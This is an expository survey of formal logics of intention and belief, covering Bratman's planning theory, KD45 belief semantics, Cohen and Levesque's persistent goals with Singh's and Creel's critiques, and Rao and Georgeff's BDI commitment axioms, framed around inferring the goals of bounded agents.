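# Logics of Intention and Belief, and Inferring the Goals of Bounded Agents

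## What an intention is and how logic represents one

A logic of intention is a formal theory of how an agent's beliefs, goals and commitments relate to one another. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have built such theories since the 1980s. They start from a fairly ordinary notion of intention as a commitment to an action or outcome that guides further planning and resists reconsideration. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday has decided to do so, at least for now, and plans the rest of the weekend around the flight.

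A theory of this kind has two uses. A designer can use it to specify which intentions an agent with given beliefs and goals should form, and how long the agent should keep them before dropping them. An observer can use the same rules to infer which beliefs and goals would have produced an agent's behaviour. Inferring goals from behaviour is called goal attribution. It works only to the extent that the agent follows the rules, and every real agent is bounded, meaning that it has limited time, memory or computation for reasoning and planning. The main difficulty of the subject is determining how much an observer can learn about bounded agents from logics that describe ideal ones.

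### Intentions as parts of plans

An older view in the philosophy of action does not treat intentions as a separate state of mind. Suppose a man wants to signal for a cab, believes that raising his arm will do it, and raises his arm. On this view, he acts with an intention as long as his movement stands in the right relation, perhaps a causal one, to that desire and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Donald Davidson, who had given this reductive view an influential form, came to see that it could not easily accommodate intentions about the future. A person may intend to write a book review before opening the book, and then there is no action for the desire and belief to explain.

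The philosopher Michael Bratman began with intentions about the future. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans and identifies them by their role in an agent's thinking. His later summary of the theory, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, uses the example of a traveller who intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening.

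Having formed the intention, the traveller must work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. Bratman calls this requirement means-end coherence. A plan may be sketchy at first, but the agent must fill in the means by the time they are needed. The traveller's other intentions limit his options. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so the limousine is inadmissible and he does not consider it. He chooses between the remaining options, a cab and a bus, by weighing speed and convenience against cost. His desires and beliefs still guide the choice, but only among the options his earlier intentions leave open.

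Two further features of intentions make this possible. First, intentions control conduct. If the traveller plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one, whereas an ordinary desire for a cab would be only one influence on what he does. Second, intentions resist reconsideration. Once he has settled on Sunday, he will not normally reconsider unless a relevant belief or desire changes, and even then he will resist to some extent.

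In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that intentions, unlike even strong desires, are subject to a demand he calls strong consistency. It should be possible to carry out all of an agent's intentions together in a world where her beliefs are true. A person may want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is no time for both, and nobody would call her irrational. If she intends to do both, she is open to criticism. Bratman adds that people sometimes settle on one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. The choice then guides their later conduct in a way that the evenly balanced desires could not.

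Intentions differ from beliefs too. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), a survey of formal theories of belief, desire and intention, explains the difference using Bratman's notion of a pro-attitude, an attitude towards an action that helps motivate it. Desires and intentions are pro-attitudes, but beliefs typically are not. Even so, some philosophers hold that anyone who intends to do something believes they will do it. Bratman does not rely on that claim, and he allows that a player may intend to hit a target while doubting that she will.

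Bratman uses such a player to argue that a person can do something intentionally without having intended that very thing. She plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and each has a target that is hard to hit. She knows the machines are linked so that she cannot hit both targets, but she tries for both because there is a reward for hitting either. She hits the first through skill and in just the way she was trying to, so surely she hit it intentionally. If that implied that she intended to hit it, she must also have intended to hit the second, since she tried for both in the same way. Her intentions would then conflict with her knowledge that she could not hit both, yet her strategy seems perfectly sensible. If Bratman is right, an observer cannot tell what an agent intended just by establishing that an action was no accident.

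Hugh McCann objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that this forces Bratman to multiply intention-like states, because the player must now stand in some other relation to the target, a mere "endeavouring". One alternative is to say that she does intend both hits and that good reasons can outweigh the demand for consistency. An observer who accepts this alternative can no longer reject an attribution merely because it makes the agent's intentions conflict. Other philosophers have returned to reducing intention to desire and belief about means. Bratman himself has revised the grounds of the theory. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he holds that the usefulness of planning does not fully explain why the norms bind in a particular case, and he adds the idea that they track conditions of an agent's self-governance.

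### Why limited time makes plans useful

People plan for two reasons. The first is that deliberation takes time and other resources, which limits how much of it anyone can do at the moment of action. Deciding earlier lets careful thought shape what a person does when such thought will be impossible. People are not, in Bratman's phrase, "frictionless deliberators"; an agent who could always work out the best action instantly would have less need to decide in advance. The second reason is coordination, with one's own later activities and with other people. The traveller's spouse, for example, can arrange to meet the flight.

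Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this into a design for artificial agents. They call an agent resource bounded if it cannot perform arbitrarily large computations in constant time, which is true of both people and robots. The longer such an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in the meantime and undermine the assumptions behind its deliberation. They observe that decision theory takes the list of options as given and identifies the one with the highest expected utility. Planning programs of the time searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, typically on the assumption that the world would not change during the search.

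In their design, an agent's existing plans reduce the reasoning she has to do. An agent who has planned to attend a meeting reasons about how to get there in time, ignores options that would make her miss it, and assumes in further planning that she will be there. Her plans stay partial because her knowledge is also limited and details about the distant future are often not worth settling. She may decide to buy a book and leave open whether to pay by cash or card. Leaving this open affects what else she can plan, because spending all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan merely to buy it.

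The filter that removes incompatible options saves effort only if it takes less work than the deliberation it replaces. Bratman and colleagues suggest checking something simple, such as whether a new option overlaps in time with an action already planned. They accept that simple filters may let through options that conflict with the agent's plans and block options that do not. They also provide an override that lets a sufficiently important problem or opportunity past the filter. If an option fails the filter and triggers no override, the agent never deliberates about it, although Bratman and colleagues note that a designer or other observer may be able to work out what proper deliberation would have concluded. This complicates goal attribution, because the agent's failure to take an option may show nothing about how she would have ranked it.

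### Belief as truth in all accessible worlds

Bratman's theory has no formal semantics. Logicians supplied one using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. For each agent and each world *w*, the model specifies a set of accessible worlds, which are those compatible with what the agent believes at *w*. The agent believes a proposition φ at *w*, written Bel φ, exactly when φ is true in every accessible world.

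Suppose the traveller is sure a cab will come but does not know whether the bus is running. Two worlds are accessible, one with a cab and a bus and the other with a cab and no bus. "A cab will come" is true in both, so he believes it. "The bus is running" is true in one and false in the other, so he believes neither that it is running nor that it is not. The model also permits false beliefs. If the cab drivers are on strike and no cab will come, his belief about the cab is false and the actual world is not among the accessible ones.

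These logics represent goals and intentions the same way they represent beliefs, giving each its own set of accessible worlds. The logics differ mainly in how they relate these sets to the belief worlds and to time. The standard logic of belief is called KD45, after its four characteristic rules.

| Rule | Formula | In words | Condition on the accessible worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Bel(φ → ψ) → (Bel φ → Bel ψ) | An agent who believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, believes ψ | None |
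| D | Bel φ → ¬Bel ¬φ | An agent does not believe both φ and its negation | At least one world is accessible from every world |
| 4 | Bel φ → Bel Bel φ | An agent who believes φ believes that it does | If *u* is accessible from *w* and *v* from *u*, then *v* is accessible from *w* |
| 5 | ¬Bel φ → Bel ¬Bel φ | An agent who does not believe φ believes that it does not | If *u* and *v* are both accessible from *w*, then *v* is accessible from *u* |

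Each condition guarantees its rule. If no world were accessible, every proposition would count as true in all accessible worlds and the agent would believe contradictions, so D needs at least one accessible world. For rule 4, suppose φ is true in every world accessible from *w*. Any world reachable from *w* in two steps is also reachable in one, so φ is true there too, and Bel φ is therefore true in every world accessible from *w*. For rule 5, suppose the agent does not believe φ at *w*. Then φ is false in some accessible world *v*. The condition makes *v* accessible from every world *u* that is accessible from *w*, so the agent does not believe φ at any such *u*. At *w*, it therefore believes that it does not believe φ.

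K requires no condition because it follows from the definition of belief. If φ → ψ and φ are true in all the accessible worlds, ψ is too. Since logical truths hold in all worlds, the definition also implies that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. This idealisation is called logical omniscience, and no bounded agent satisfies it.

### Time as a line and time as a tree

Intentions concern the future, so the logics add operators for time. F φ ("eventually φ") is true at a moment if φ is true then or at some later moment, though some authors count only later moments. G φ ("always φ") is true if φ holds from that moment on, which is the same as ¬F ¬φ. On the standard reading, φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true if ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every moment until then. When these operators are combined with belief, their order matters. Bel F φ means that the agent now believes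 φ will happen, while F Bel φ means that the agent will come to believe φ. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, whose logic has all three operators, define an intention as a kind of persistent goal, which the agent keeps until it believes the outcome has been achieved or is impossible.

In Cohen and Levesque's models time is a line: each world has a single course of events. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff make each world a tree, with one past and a branching future. Rao and Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, illustrate the difference with a politician, Phil, who sits in the House of Representatives. He can stand for the House again, which he is sure to win, or stand for the Senate, which he may win or lose, or retire. (In the original he can also commission an opinion poll first.)

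If time is modeled as a line, four worlds are compatible with Phil's beliefs: he keeps his House seat, he runs for the Senate and wins, he runs and loses, or he retires. The structure of this model does not distinguish what Phil decides from what the voters decide. If time is modeled as a tree, two worlds are enough, one in which he would win a Senate race and one in which he would lose it. Each world has three branches, because Phil can keep his House seat, run for the Senate, or retire. The tree model therefore represents Phil's uncertainty with separate worlds and his choices with branches within each world.

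The tree needs two more operators. A course of events is *optional* if it occurs on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it occurs on all of them. Phil believes that standing for the Senate is optional, since both of his belief worlds have a branch on which he stands. The nearest equivalent in the linear model is that he does not rule out standing, in the same way that he might not rule out rain. Trees also make it easy to show an option that the agent recognises but does not pursue. Phil has no interest in retiring, so Rao and Georgeff include the retirement branch in his belief worlds and leave it out of his goal worlds. To represent his intentions, they prune the trees further, leaving only the branches he commits himself to.

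An observer sees only the branch that Phil takes. To infer Phil's goals from the fact that he stood for the House, the observer must also assume something about which other branches Phil believed were open to him.

### The intentional stance

An earlier essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, *Intentional Systems* (1971), examines the observer's assumptions by asking how a person might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, she would use the laws of nature to trace the machine's states, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, she would work from the program and assume that every part functions properly, but Dennett judged the best programs of the day too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the observer ascribes beliefs and desires to a system,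 assumes that it is rational, and works out what it would then be reasonable for it to do. For the chess computer, this means finding the most rational move given the goals and rules of chess and the information the machine has.

People use this method with animals as well as machines. Imagine a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. An observer who assumes that the mouse has noticed both, wants to eat and wants to avoid the cat will predict that it goes for the cheese, without knowing anything about how mice are trained. Dennett argues that the observer must also assume that the mouse believes what follows from its beliefs. Otherwise the observer could not rule out its doing something utterly stupid given those beliefs, and ascribing beliefs and desires to it would have no predictive power. Anyone who explains behaviour by beliefs and desires makes this working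 assumption, which closely resembles the idealisation built into KD45.

The same method can be run backwards to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, but one action can have several explanations. If the mouse heads for the cat, it may not have seen the cat, it may have a goal that outweighs safety, or it may be deranged. Dennett observes that when predictions fail, people usually revise the information or the weights of the goals they ascribed to the agent before they question its rationality as a whole. He grants that these ascriptions are circular, since inferring desires from an action requires assumptions about beliefs, and vice versa. For living creatures, he constrains the ascriptions using their survival needs, regularities in their behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed them well. These constraints are much more useful for explaining a hungry mouse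 than a politician choosing between the House and the Senate.

Dennett's *True Believers* sets out two opposed views on the separate question of whether a successful attribution describes anything inside the agent. Realists compare having a belief to carrying a virus, which is an internal fact that observers can make good guesses about. Interpretationists compare it to having style or talent. If the realists are right, two observers who predict an agent equally well by attributing different goals to it cannot both have described it correctly. If the interpretationists are right, it is less clear that the observers disagree about a fact.

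Dennett's examples explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, but Bratman's planning agents show that an observer may also need to know an agent's earlier plans. The traveller had already arranged to see a friend, so he let the afternoon limousine go without comparing it with the cab he later took. An observer who didn't know about the arrangement could conclude from this that he prefers cabs.

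## Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention as a persistent goal

Bratman treated intention as an attitude distinct from any combination of beliefs and desires, so Meyer and colleagues find it surprising that Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque set out to define it in terms of belief, choice, time and action. Cohen and Levesque gave a first version in the six-page *Intention = Choice + Commitment* (1987). *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990) worked it out in full and introduced the problem with a story about a household robot called Willie.

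A robot named Willie agrees to bring its owner a beer but brings nothing, explaining that it had intended to fetch one and then decided to do something else. The manufacturer makes Willie more committed. The next time, the owner cancels her request, but Willie delivers the beer anyway. After more repairs, she asks for the last bottle in the house. Willie fetches it, smashes it on the way back, and later points out that its specification lets it drop a commitment that has become impossible. All three failures concern when an agent may give up a goal, and much of Cohen and Levesque's definition addresses that question.

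### Choice, achievement and persistence

Belief in this theory follows the KD45 rules. Choice has its own set of accessible worlds, which is never empty, and Goal φ is true when φ holds in all of these chosen worlds. Cohen and Levesque connect belief and choice through a condition called realism, which requires every chosen world to be one that the agent believes possible.

An agent therefore cannot choose φ if it believes φ to be false, because φ is then false in every chosen world. A traveller convinced that no planes fly on Sunday cannot choose to fly home that day. Realism also implies Bel φ → Goal φ, because whatever is true in all the belief worlds is true in all the chosen worlds. Oddly, a traveller who is sure that the flight will be bumpy thereby "chooses" a bumpy flight. Meyer and colleagues suggest thinking of Goal as a desire already filtered by the agent's beliefs about what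 is feasible. Realism still allows an agent to choose change, since someone who believes that it is raining now can choose that the rain stop later.

An observer who establishes Goal φ has therefore learned little, as φ may be something the agent merely takes for granted. An achievement goal is narrower:

AGoal φ = Goal Later φ ∧ Bel ¬φ

Later φ means that φ is false now and true at some later moment (¬φ ∧ F φ). The agent chooses that φ become true and believes that it is false now. This excludes goals of keeping things as they are, such as staying dry.

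Adding commitment turns this into a persistent goal:

PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ Before(Bel φ ∨ Bel G ¬φ, ¬Goal Later φ)

Before(α, β) means that if β ever becomes true, α becomes true at that moment or earlier. So the agent has φ as an achievement goal, and it will not stop choosing φ until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true. The first Willie had chosen to bring the beer, but nothing required it to keep that goal. The new clause also explains why Willie tries again if it reaches for the bottle and misses. It knows that it has not delivered the beer and believes that it still can, so it may not drop the goal.

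The second Willie had a persistent goal of exactly this kind, and "never mind" was not among the grounds for dropping it. Cohen and Levesque therefore add a relevance condition ψ, the reason for which the agent adopted the goal:

PRGoal(φ, ψ) = AGoal φ ∧ Before(Bel φ ∨ Bel G ¬φ ∨ Bel ¬ψ, ¬Goal Later φ)

The agent may now also drop φ once it believes that ψ is false. If ψ is "the owner wants a beer", Willie can stop when the owner changes her mind. ψ may also be another intention. If someone plans to catch the seven o'clock train only because she intends to spend the weekend in Paris, she can drop that plan when she decides not to go to Paris.

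Smashing the bottle is harder to rule out, because the definition lets an agent give up an impossible goal no matter how it became impossible. Realism partly prevents it. As long as Willie has the goal, every world it chooses contains a later delivery. If it also chose to smash the bottle first, believing that no delivery could follow, its chosen worlds would contain no delivery, so it cannot make both choices at once. The same reasoning gives the theory its version of Bratman's filter. But the formulas do not govern how Willie forms its beliefs, so a robot that simply became convinced that it was about to smash the bottle could drop the goal.

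Whether an agent has a persistent goal depends partly on what the agent will do later. Creel (2005) observes in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a thesis on the theory, that an agent need not know that the Before clause is true of it and can be mistaken about its own commitments. An observer is no better able to tell, since two people may believe and choose the same things today, yet only one of them has a persistent goal because the other will lose interest next week.

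An observer who has correctly identified a persistent goal can infer little else from it. A host can be committed to having both bread and soup on the table without being committed to each, because the bread may be there already. A person can be committed to being in Paris and committed to being in Rome without being committed to being in both at once. She can also be committed to being in one or the other without settling on either. An observer can rule out persistent goals for both φ and ¬φ, since the agent would have to believe both false. And if two propositions are logically equivalent, a persistent goal for one is a persistent goal for the other.

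### Intending an action and intending an outcome

Not every persistent goal is an intention. By realism, a person who is sure before dawn that the sun will rise has a persistent goal that it rise, provided she keeps expecting it until it happens. Cohen and Levesque exclude such cases by defining an intention as a commitment to having *done* something.

They need some notation for events. Happens *a* means that *a* occurs next, and Done *a* means that *a* has just occurred. A semicolon joins events in sequence, and φ? is a test that takes no time and succeeds if φ is true. An intention to perform an action is then

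Intend₁ *a* = PGoal Done((Bel Happens *a*)? ; *a*)

In words, the agent has a persistent goal of having done *a* directly after believing that it was about to do *a*. Without the belief condition, doing *a* by accident would be enough. Suppose Willie intends to switch off a lamp and, while turning round to look for the switch, knocks it with an elbow. Willie has switched off the lamp, but without believing that it was about to do so, so it has not carried out its intention.

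An agent may also intend that something be so before it has decided how. For this Cohen and Levesque use a longer definition:

Intend₂ φ = PGoal ∃*e* Done((Bel ∃*e′* Happens(*e′* ; φ?) ∧ ¬Goal ¬Happens(*e* ; φ?))? ; *e* ; φ?)

Here *e* is what the agent actually does and *e′* is whatever it expects to do. Just before starting, the agent must believe that something it is about to do will bring about φ. Its choices must also not rule out that *e* will bring about φ.

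An example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows why both parts are needed. A man intends to kill his uncle. On the drive to the uncle's house, the intention agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. When he set out, the man may well have believed that something he was about to do would kill his uncle. But he did not do it by crashing the car in any of the worlds he had chosen, so his choices ruled out *e*, and he did not kill his uncle in the way the definition requires. An observer who knew only that he wanted his uncle dead and then caused the death could not distinguish this case from one in which he carried out his intention. She would also need to know what, just before the crash, he expected to do.

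Meyer and colleagues give a simpler definition, in which an agent intends φ if it has φ as a persistent goal and believes that some action of its own will eventually bring φ about. This definition is easier to apply, but it does not restrict how the outcome comes about, so the crash would satisfy the goal. Both definitions also require the agent to believe that it will succeed, which Bratman does not require. If Bratman's video-game player shoots without believing that she is about to hit the target, then by Cohen and Levesque's definition her shot does not carry out an intention to hit it, even if the shot is perfect.

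### From a persistent goal to its outcome

A persistent goal would be more informative to an observer if it implied something about what will happen. Cohen and Levesque prove a theorem of this kind, with the help of an assumption that no agent keeps a goal for ever:

F ¬Goal Later φ

In other words, at some point the agent no longer chooses that φ come true later. Cohen and Levesque wanted this assumption to exclude both endless deferral and endless pursuit. Its name varies between writers. Creel calls it "no infinite persistence" and uses "no infinite deferral" for a different assumption, which he proposes as part of his repair.

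The theorem is called "from persistence to eventualities":

PGoal φ ∧ G Competent φ ∧ ¬Before(Bel G ¬φ, ¬Goal Later φ) → F φ

It has three premises:

- The agent has φ as a persistent goal.
- The agent is always competent about φ, which means that whenever it believes φ, φ is true.
- The agent does not come to believe that φ will never be true before it drops the goal.

The proof is short. The agent eventually drops the goal. Because the goal is persistent, the agent must by then have come to believe either that φ is true or that it never will be. The last premise rules out the second belief, so at some moment the agent believes that φ is true. Since the agent is competent about φ, φ is true at that moment.

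The formula for the last premise is stronger than it looks. By definition, the negation of a Before formula implies that the agent drops the goal at some point, so the proof does not need the assumption that every goal comes to an end. The assumption matters if one supposes only that the agent never loses hope, since an agent might then keep both its hope and its goal forever. This difference affects how much a repair has to change.

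### Singh's objections

In *A Critical Examination of the Cohen-Levesque Theory of Intentions* (1992), the computer scientist Munindar Singh argued that the theorem makes success far too easy. His example was the proposition that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. If Singh has this as a persistent goal, never comes to believe that Kohl will not get there, and never believes that Kohl is there unless he is, the theorem implies that Kohl will reach the summit. This holds even if Kohl does not try, Singh does not help him, and Kohl does not know that anyone has the goal.

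The theorem does not imply that Singh has any power over Kohl. If Kohl never climbs Everest, and Singh neither loses hope nor makes a mistake, then Singh has no permitted way to drop the goal. Since the theory assumes that every goal ends, his must have ended in some other way, perhaps through boredom, which means it was never persistent. This reading makes the theorem less absurd, but also of little use for prediction, because an observer who knows that Singh is hopeful and careful cannot be sure that his goal is persistent without knowing how things turn out.

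Singh's own remedy is to base success on ability. "Fanaticism is no cure for incompetence", he writes in a later book chapter, *Combining Intentions and Know-How*. A man who intends to swim across a river may not reach the other side if he walks away from the bank, or if he only knows how to cross by bridge. In Singh's logic, an agent's strategy selects an action only if the agent knows that it can perform the action and that, whatever the result, it will either have completed the strategy or know how to continue. If the strategy selects any actions, Singh requires the agent to perform one of them. An agent that has a strategy and knows how to follow it therefore keeps taking suitable steps until it succeeds.

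The same rule would save Buridan's donkey, which starves between two equally tempting bales of hay, by requiring it to step towards one of them. Singh concedes that no real action is guaranteed to succeed. He knows how to drive to work, but his car may break down or a bridge may collapse. His results therefore hold only under normal conditions, and he leaves open how an agent or anyone else would work out whether conditions are normal. Even so, he is right to ask the observer to establish what the agent can do, because its success depends on that as well as on how stubborn it is.

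His second objection is that, on the original definition, an agent cannot intend the same action twice in a row. An agent that has just carried out an intention to do *a*, and knows it, believes that it has just done *a* after believing that it was about to. To intend *a* again, it would need to have exactly this as an achievement goal, but no agent can have an achievement goal that it believes already achieved. This result conflicts with Cohen and Levesque's claim that whoever intends to do *a* and then *b* also intends to do *a*. Creel gives the example of a farmer who raised alfalfa last season and now plans to raise alfalfa and then beans. This is a reasonable plan, but the definition implies that the farmer does not intend to raise alfalfa.

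Singh also describes a man who runs a cafeteria and has two orders, one for coffee and one for tea. For each, he must pick up a cup, pour the drink and take it to the table. He picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour, because that may depend on which is ready or whether someone is blocking the way to one of the pots. At this point he does not believe that he is about to perform the whole coffee sequence or the whole tea sequence. Intend₁ requires such a belief before the sequence begins, so by this definition, if he goes on to serve coffee, he will not have carried out an intention to serve it.

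Creel notes that the story does not quite show that the man cannot hold both intentions. He could be committed to serving each drink at some later time, and to settling on the full sequence before he starts. But he cannot fulfil the intentions in the ordinary way, by deciding as he goes. An observer watching him pick up the cup would have to conclude that he will serve the drink unintentionally, whichever drink it is. That conclusion is plainly wrong about a competent waiter, and also about Bratman's planners, who act on partial plans all the time.

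### What the 2007 repair fixes

In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007), which shares its title with Creel's thesis, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger answered Singh by separating two kinds of intention. A weak intention is a commitment for the future, and the agent need not yet have a complete plan. A strong intention adds the belief that the agent is about to succeed. Both kinds of intention to act include an expected outcome, *s*. The test *s*¿ succeeds if this outcome occurs.

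| Attitude | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak intention to act | ∃*s* PGoal Done(*a* ; *s*¿) | The agent is committed to having done *a* with some particular outcome |
| Strong intention to act | ∃*s* (PGoal Done(*a* ; *s*¿) ∧ Bel Happens(*a* ; *s*¿)) | It also believes that it is about to do *a* with that outcome |
| Weak intention that φ | PGoal ∃*a* Done(*a* ; φ?) | The agent is committed to bringing about φ by some action of its own |
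| Strong intention that φ | Weak intention that φ ∧ ∃*e* Bel Happens(*e* ; φ?) | It also believes that it is about to do something that will bring about φ |

The cafeteria problem disappears because the man has weak intentions to serve coffee and to serve tea, neither of which requires him to foresee the whole sequence of actions when he picks up the cup. Once he decides which drink to pour, he can form a strong intention to finish serving it. An observer can attribute both weak intentions to him from the start and wait to see which one he acts on.

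A weak intention can be fulfilled by accident, because it no longer contains the belief that ruled this out. Creel and colleagues accept that the man who runs over his uncle fulfils his weak intention to kill him. They add that he could not have had a strong intention to do it that way, since he did not foresee the crash. But a strong intention that φ contains the same commitment as a weak one, plus a belief about what the agent is about to do, and the crash satisfies the commitment in both cases. To tell an accident from success, an observer must compare what the man did with what he believed he was about to do. Cohen and Levesque had included this comparison in the content of the intention.

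Creel and colleagues distinguish repeated actions by their expected outcomes. A lumberjack who strikes a tree twice wants a deeper cut the second time, and someone who rings an alarm again a second later wants to warn whoever is within earshot then. If the second outcome differs from the first, the agent has not yet done what it intends to do. This seems right about the examples, and it suggests that an observer should identify repeated actions by what each one is for.

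The formal version does not achieve this, though. Creel and colleagues represent an outcome as a set of complete timelines, and *s*¿ succeeds at any time if the actual timeline belongs to the set. Suppose the lumberjack knows that he has just swung the axe. To have another swing with outcome *s* as an achievement goal, he must believe that he has not just swung with outcome *s*. Since he knows that he swung, he must believe that the actual timeline is not in *s*. Membership in the set does not change over time, so he must also believe that he will never swing with outcome *s*, and realism then prevents him from choosing to. He therefore still cannot intend the second swing. Representing outcomes as sets of moments on timelines would solve the problem, because an outcome could then be absent after one swing and present after the next.

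The repair of the Everest case is also partial. Creel's thesis assumes that every weak intention comes to an end, but no longer assumes this of every goal. Singh can then hope for ever that Kohl will reach the summit, and nothing follows about Kohl. But the theorem still follows as Cohen and Levesque stated it, because its last premise already implies that the agent drops the goal, and Creel does not change the definitions of persistent goals and competence.

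To make sure that agents do not merely wait for success, Creel and colleagues add an assumption that they call "no infinite deferral":

PGoal φ ∧ ¬Before(Bel G ¬φ, ¬Goal Later φ) → F (strong intention that φ)

If an agent has a persistent goal and does not come to believe the goal is impossible before dropping it, then at some point the agent strongly intends the outcome. If the agent's belief about its plan is correct, the outcome follows. This brings the theory closer to Singh's view that success depends on know-how, although being right about one plan on one occasion does not amount to knowing how to do something.

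As published in 2007, the new assumption applies to every persistent goal, including goals about what other people do. If the other premise holds, a person whose persistent goal is that Kohl climb Everest must at some point come to believe that she is about to cause him to climb it. Creel's thesis had applied the assumption only to agents with a weak intention, who are already committed to bringing about the outcome by their own action. That version is more plausible because it allows people to hope for things without planning to do anything about them.

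### Variants that change what may be attributed

Other logicians have altered the components of Cohen and Levesque's definition. Each change affects what an observer can attribute to an agent on the basis of the same behaviour.

*Intentionality*, a set of lecture slides on goals and intentions, groups David Sadek's 1992 work with Cohen and Levesque's. Sadek weakened realism. Under weak realism, at least one of the agent's chosen worlds must be a world that the agent believes possible, but the others need not be. A traveller who is sure that her flight will be bumpy no longer has to choose a bumpy flight, because the flight may be smooth in some of her chosen worlds. She still cannot choose a smooth flight, because that would require the flight to be smooth in all her chosen worlds, and it is bumpy in any that she believes possible.

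Under weak realism, therefore, an agent need not choose what it expects, but it still cannot choose what it believes to be false. If an observer discovers that the traveller expected a bumpy flight, the observer can conclude only that she did not choose a smooth one. On Cohen and Levesque's version, the observer would have to conclude that she chose the turbulence. The weaker condition seems closer to how people ordinarily talk about goals, but it does not allow an inference that can be useful when the observer knows a lot about an agent's beliefs and little about its preferences.

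In Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin's (2004) revision, an agent with the goal φ chooses to come to *believe* φ, written Goal F Bel φ rather than Goal F φ. According to Creel and colleagues, this logic simplifies Cohen and Levesque's system and is sound and complete, meaning that its rules prove all and only the formulas true in every model. It also defines intention without mentioning actions, whereas Creel and colleagues regard action as essential to intention.

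The change is attractive where agents check their work. Someone who posts an important letter and then asks for confirmation that it arrived seems to want to know that it arrived, and her enquiry makes little sense if she cares only about the arrival. In other cases the change gives the wrong goal. A woman of eighty plants an oak, certain that she will not live to see it fully grown. She can choose that it grow tall, but by realism she cannot choose a future in which she comes to believe that it has. The definition would also count a false report as satisfying the letter writer, although she would disagree if she learned the truth. An observer who adopts it should ask whether the agent wants the outcome or only wants to be convinced of it.

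Emiliano Lorini and Andreas Herzig added attempts to the theory. Their logic of intention and attempt distinguishes trying to do something from doing it, and holds that if an agent attempts an action and is able to perform it, the action occurs. Cohen and Levesque's definitions do not represent trying separately. If a man intends to take a cab and waves at one, but it drives past, an observer using Lorini and Herzig's logic can treat the wave as a failed attempt to take one. She can then explain why he is still on the pavement without concluding that he never wanted a cab.

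## Rules for keeping an intention and for dropping a futile one

Cohen and Levesque built commitment into their definition of intention, so an agent who gives up too early never had the intention. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) instead treats intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal, and uses a separate rule, the commitment strategy, to specify how long an agent keeps an intention. A modeler can therefore make a stubborn agent flexible by changing only that rule.

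A traveller is walking to the harbour to catch the evening ferry to an island. At first she is sure it will sail. Halfway there, she hears that the company may have cancelled it because of the wind, and begins to doubt. At the quay she learns that it has been cancelled. Here φ is the proposition "she has crossed on the evening ferry". The two logics agree about what she should do when she sets out, but not about what she should do when she begins to doubt.

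### Strong realism and the eight axioms

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent's belief, goal and intention worlds are all branching trees. A *sub-world* of a tree is the same tree with some branches removed. Strong realism requires every belief world to have a sub-world that is a goal world, and a parallel condition requires every goal world to have a sub-world that is an intention world.

While the traveller is sure of the ferry, each of her belief worlds has a branch on which she boards, another on which she turns back, and perhaps one on which she stops for dinner and misses the sailing. Her intention worlds keep only the branches on which she crosses. She therefore intends that crossing be inevitable, written Intend(inevitable F φ). Crossing is inevitable only in her intention worlds, so something could still stop her.

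Meyer and colleagues point out that this is more or less the converse of Cohen and Levesque's realism. Under realism, an agent chooses whatever she believes. Under strong realism, she believes that she has every option she adopts as a goal. Rao and Georgeff state this as the first of eight axioms:

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-goal compatibility | Goal α → Bel α | If an option is among her goals, she believes she has it |
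| Goal-intention compatibility | Intend α → Goal α | If she intends an option, it is among her goals |
| Intention to action | Intend does(*e*) → does(*e*) | If she intends to do *e* now, she attempts it |
| Beliefs about intentions | Intend φ → Bel Intend φ | She believes that she has the intentions she has |
| Beliefs about goals | Goal φ → Bel Goal φ | She believes that she has the goals she has |
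| Goals about intentions | Intend φ → Goal Intend φ | She has the goal of intending what she intends |
| Awareness of events | done(*e*) → Bel done(*e*) | If *e* has just happened, she believes that it has |
| No infinite deferral | Intend φ → inevitable F ¬Intend φ | She eventually gives up every intention |

Here α is a statement that some branch exists, such as "crossing is optional", and *e* is an action that the agent can perform directly. The two compatibility axioms follow because every branch in the pruned tree was also in the original. A statement that is true of *all* branches in the pruned tree may be false in the original, because pruning may have removed the exceptions. The traveller can therefore intend to cross on every branch without believing that she will cross on every branch.

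The axiom linking intention to action guarantees only that the agent will attempt the action. Rao and Georgeff distinguish between a thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who never tries, because the consequences differ. Meyer and colleagues find the axiom rather strict, because an agent might reasonably put an action off. But does(*e*) refers to the very next moment, so an agent who puts *e* off no longer intends to do it now.

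The last axiom cannot hold for every φ. Logical truths hold in all worlds, so an agent in this logic always intends them and can never drop them. The axiom has to be limited to formulas that could be false. Rao and Georgeff instead suggest restricting it to actions, so that an agent does not eventually have to give up goals of keeping something as it is.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

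All three commitment strategies have the same form:

Intend(inevitable F φ) → inevitable(Intend(inevitable F φ) W *R*)

W is a weak "until", so the agent keeps the intention until the release condition *R* becomes true, or forever if *R* never does. The strategies differ only in what *R* contains.

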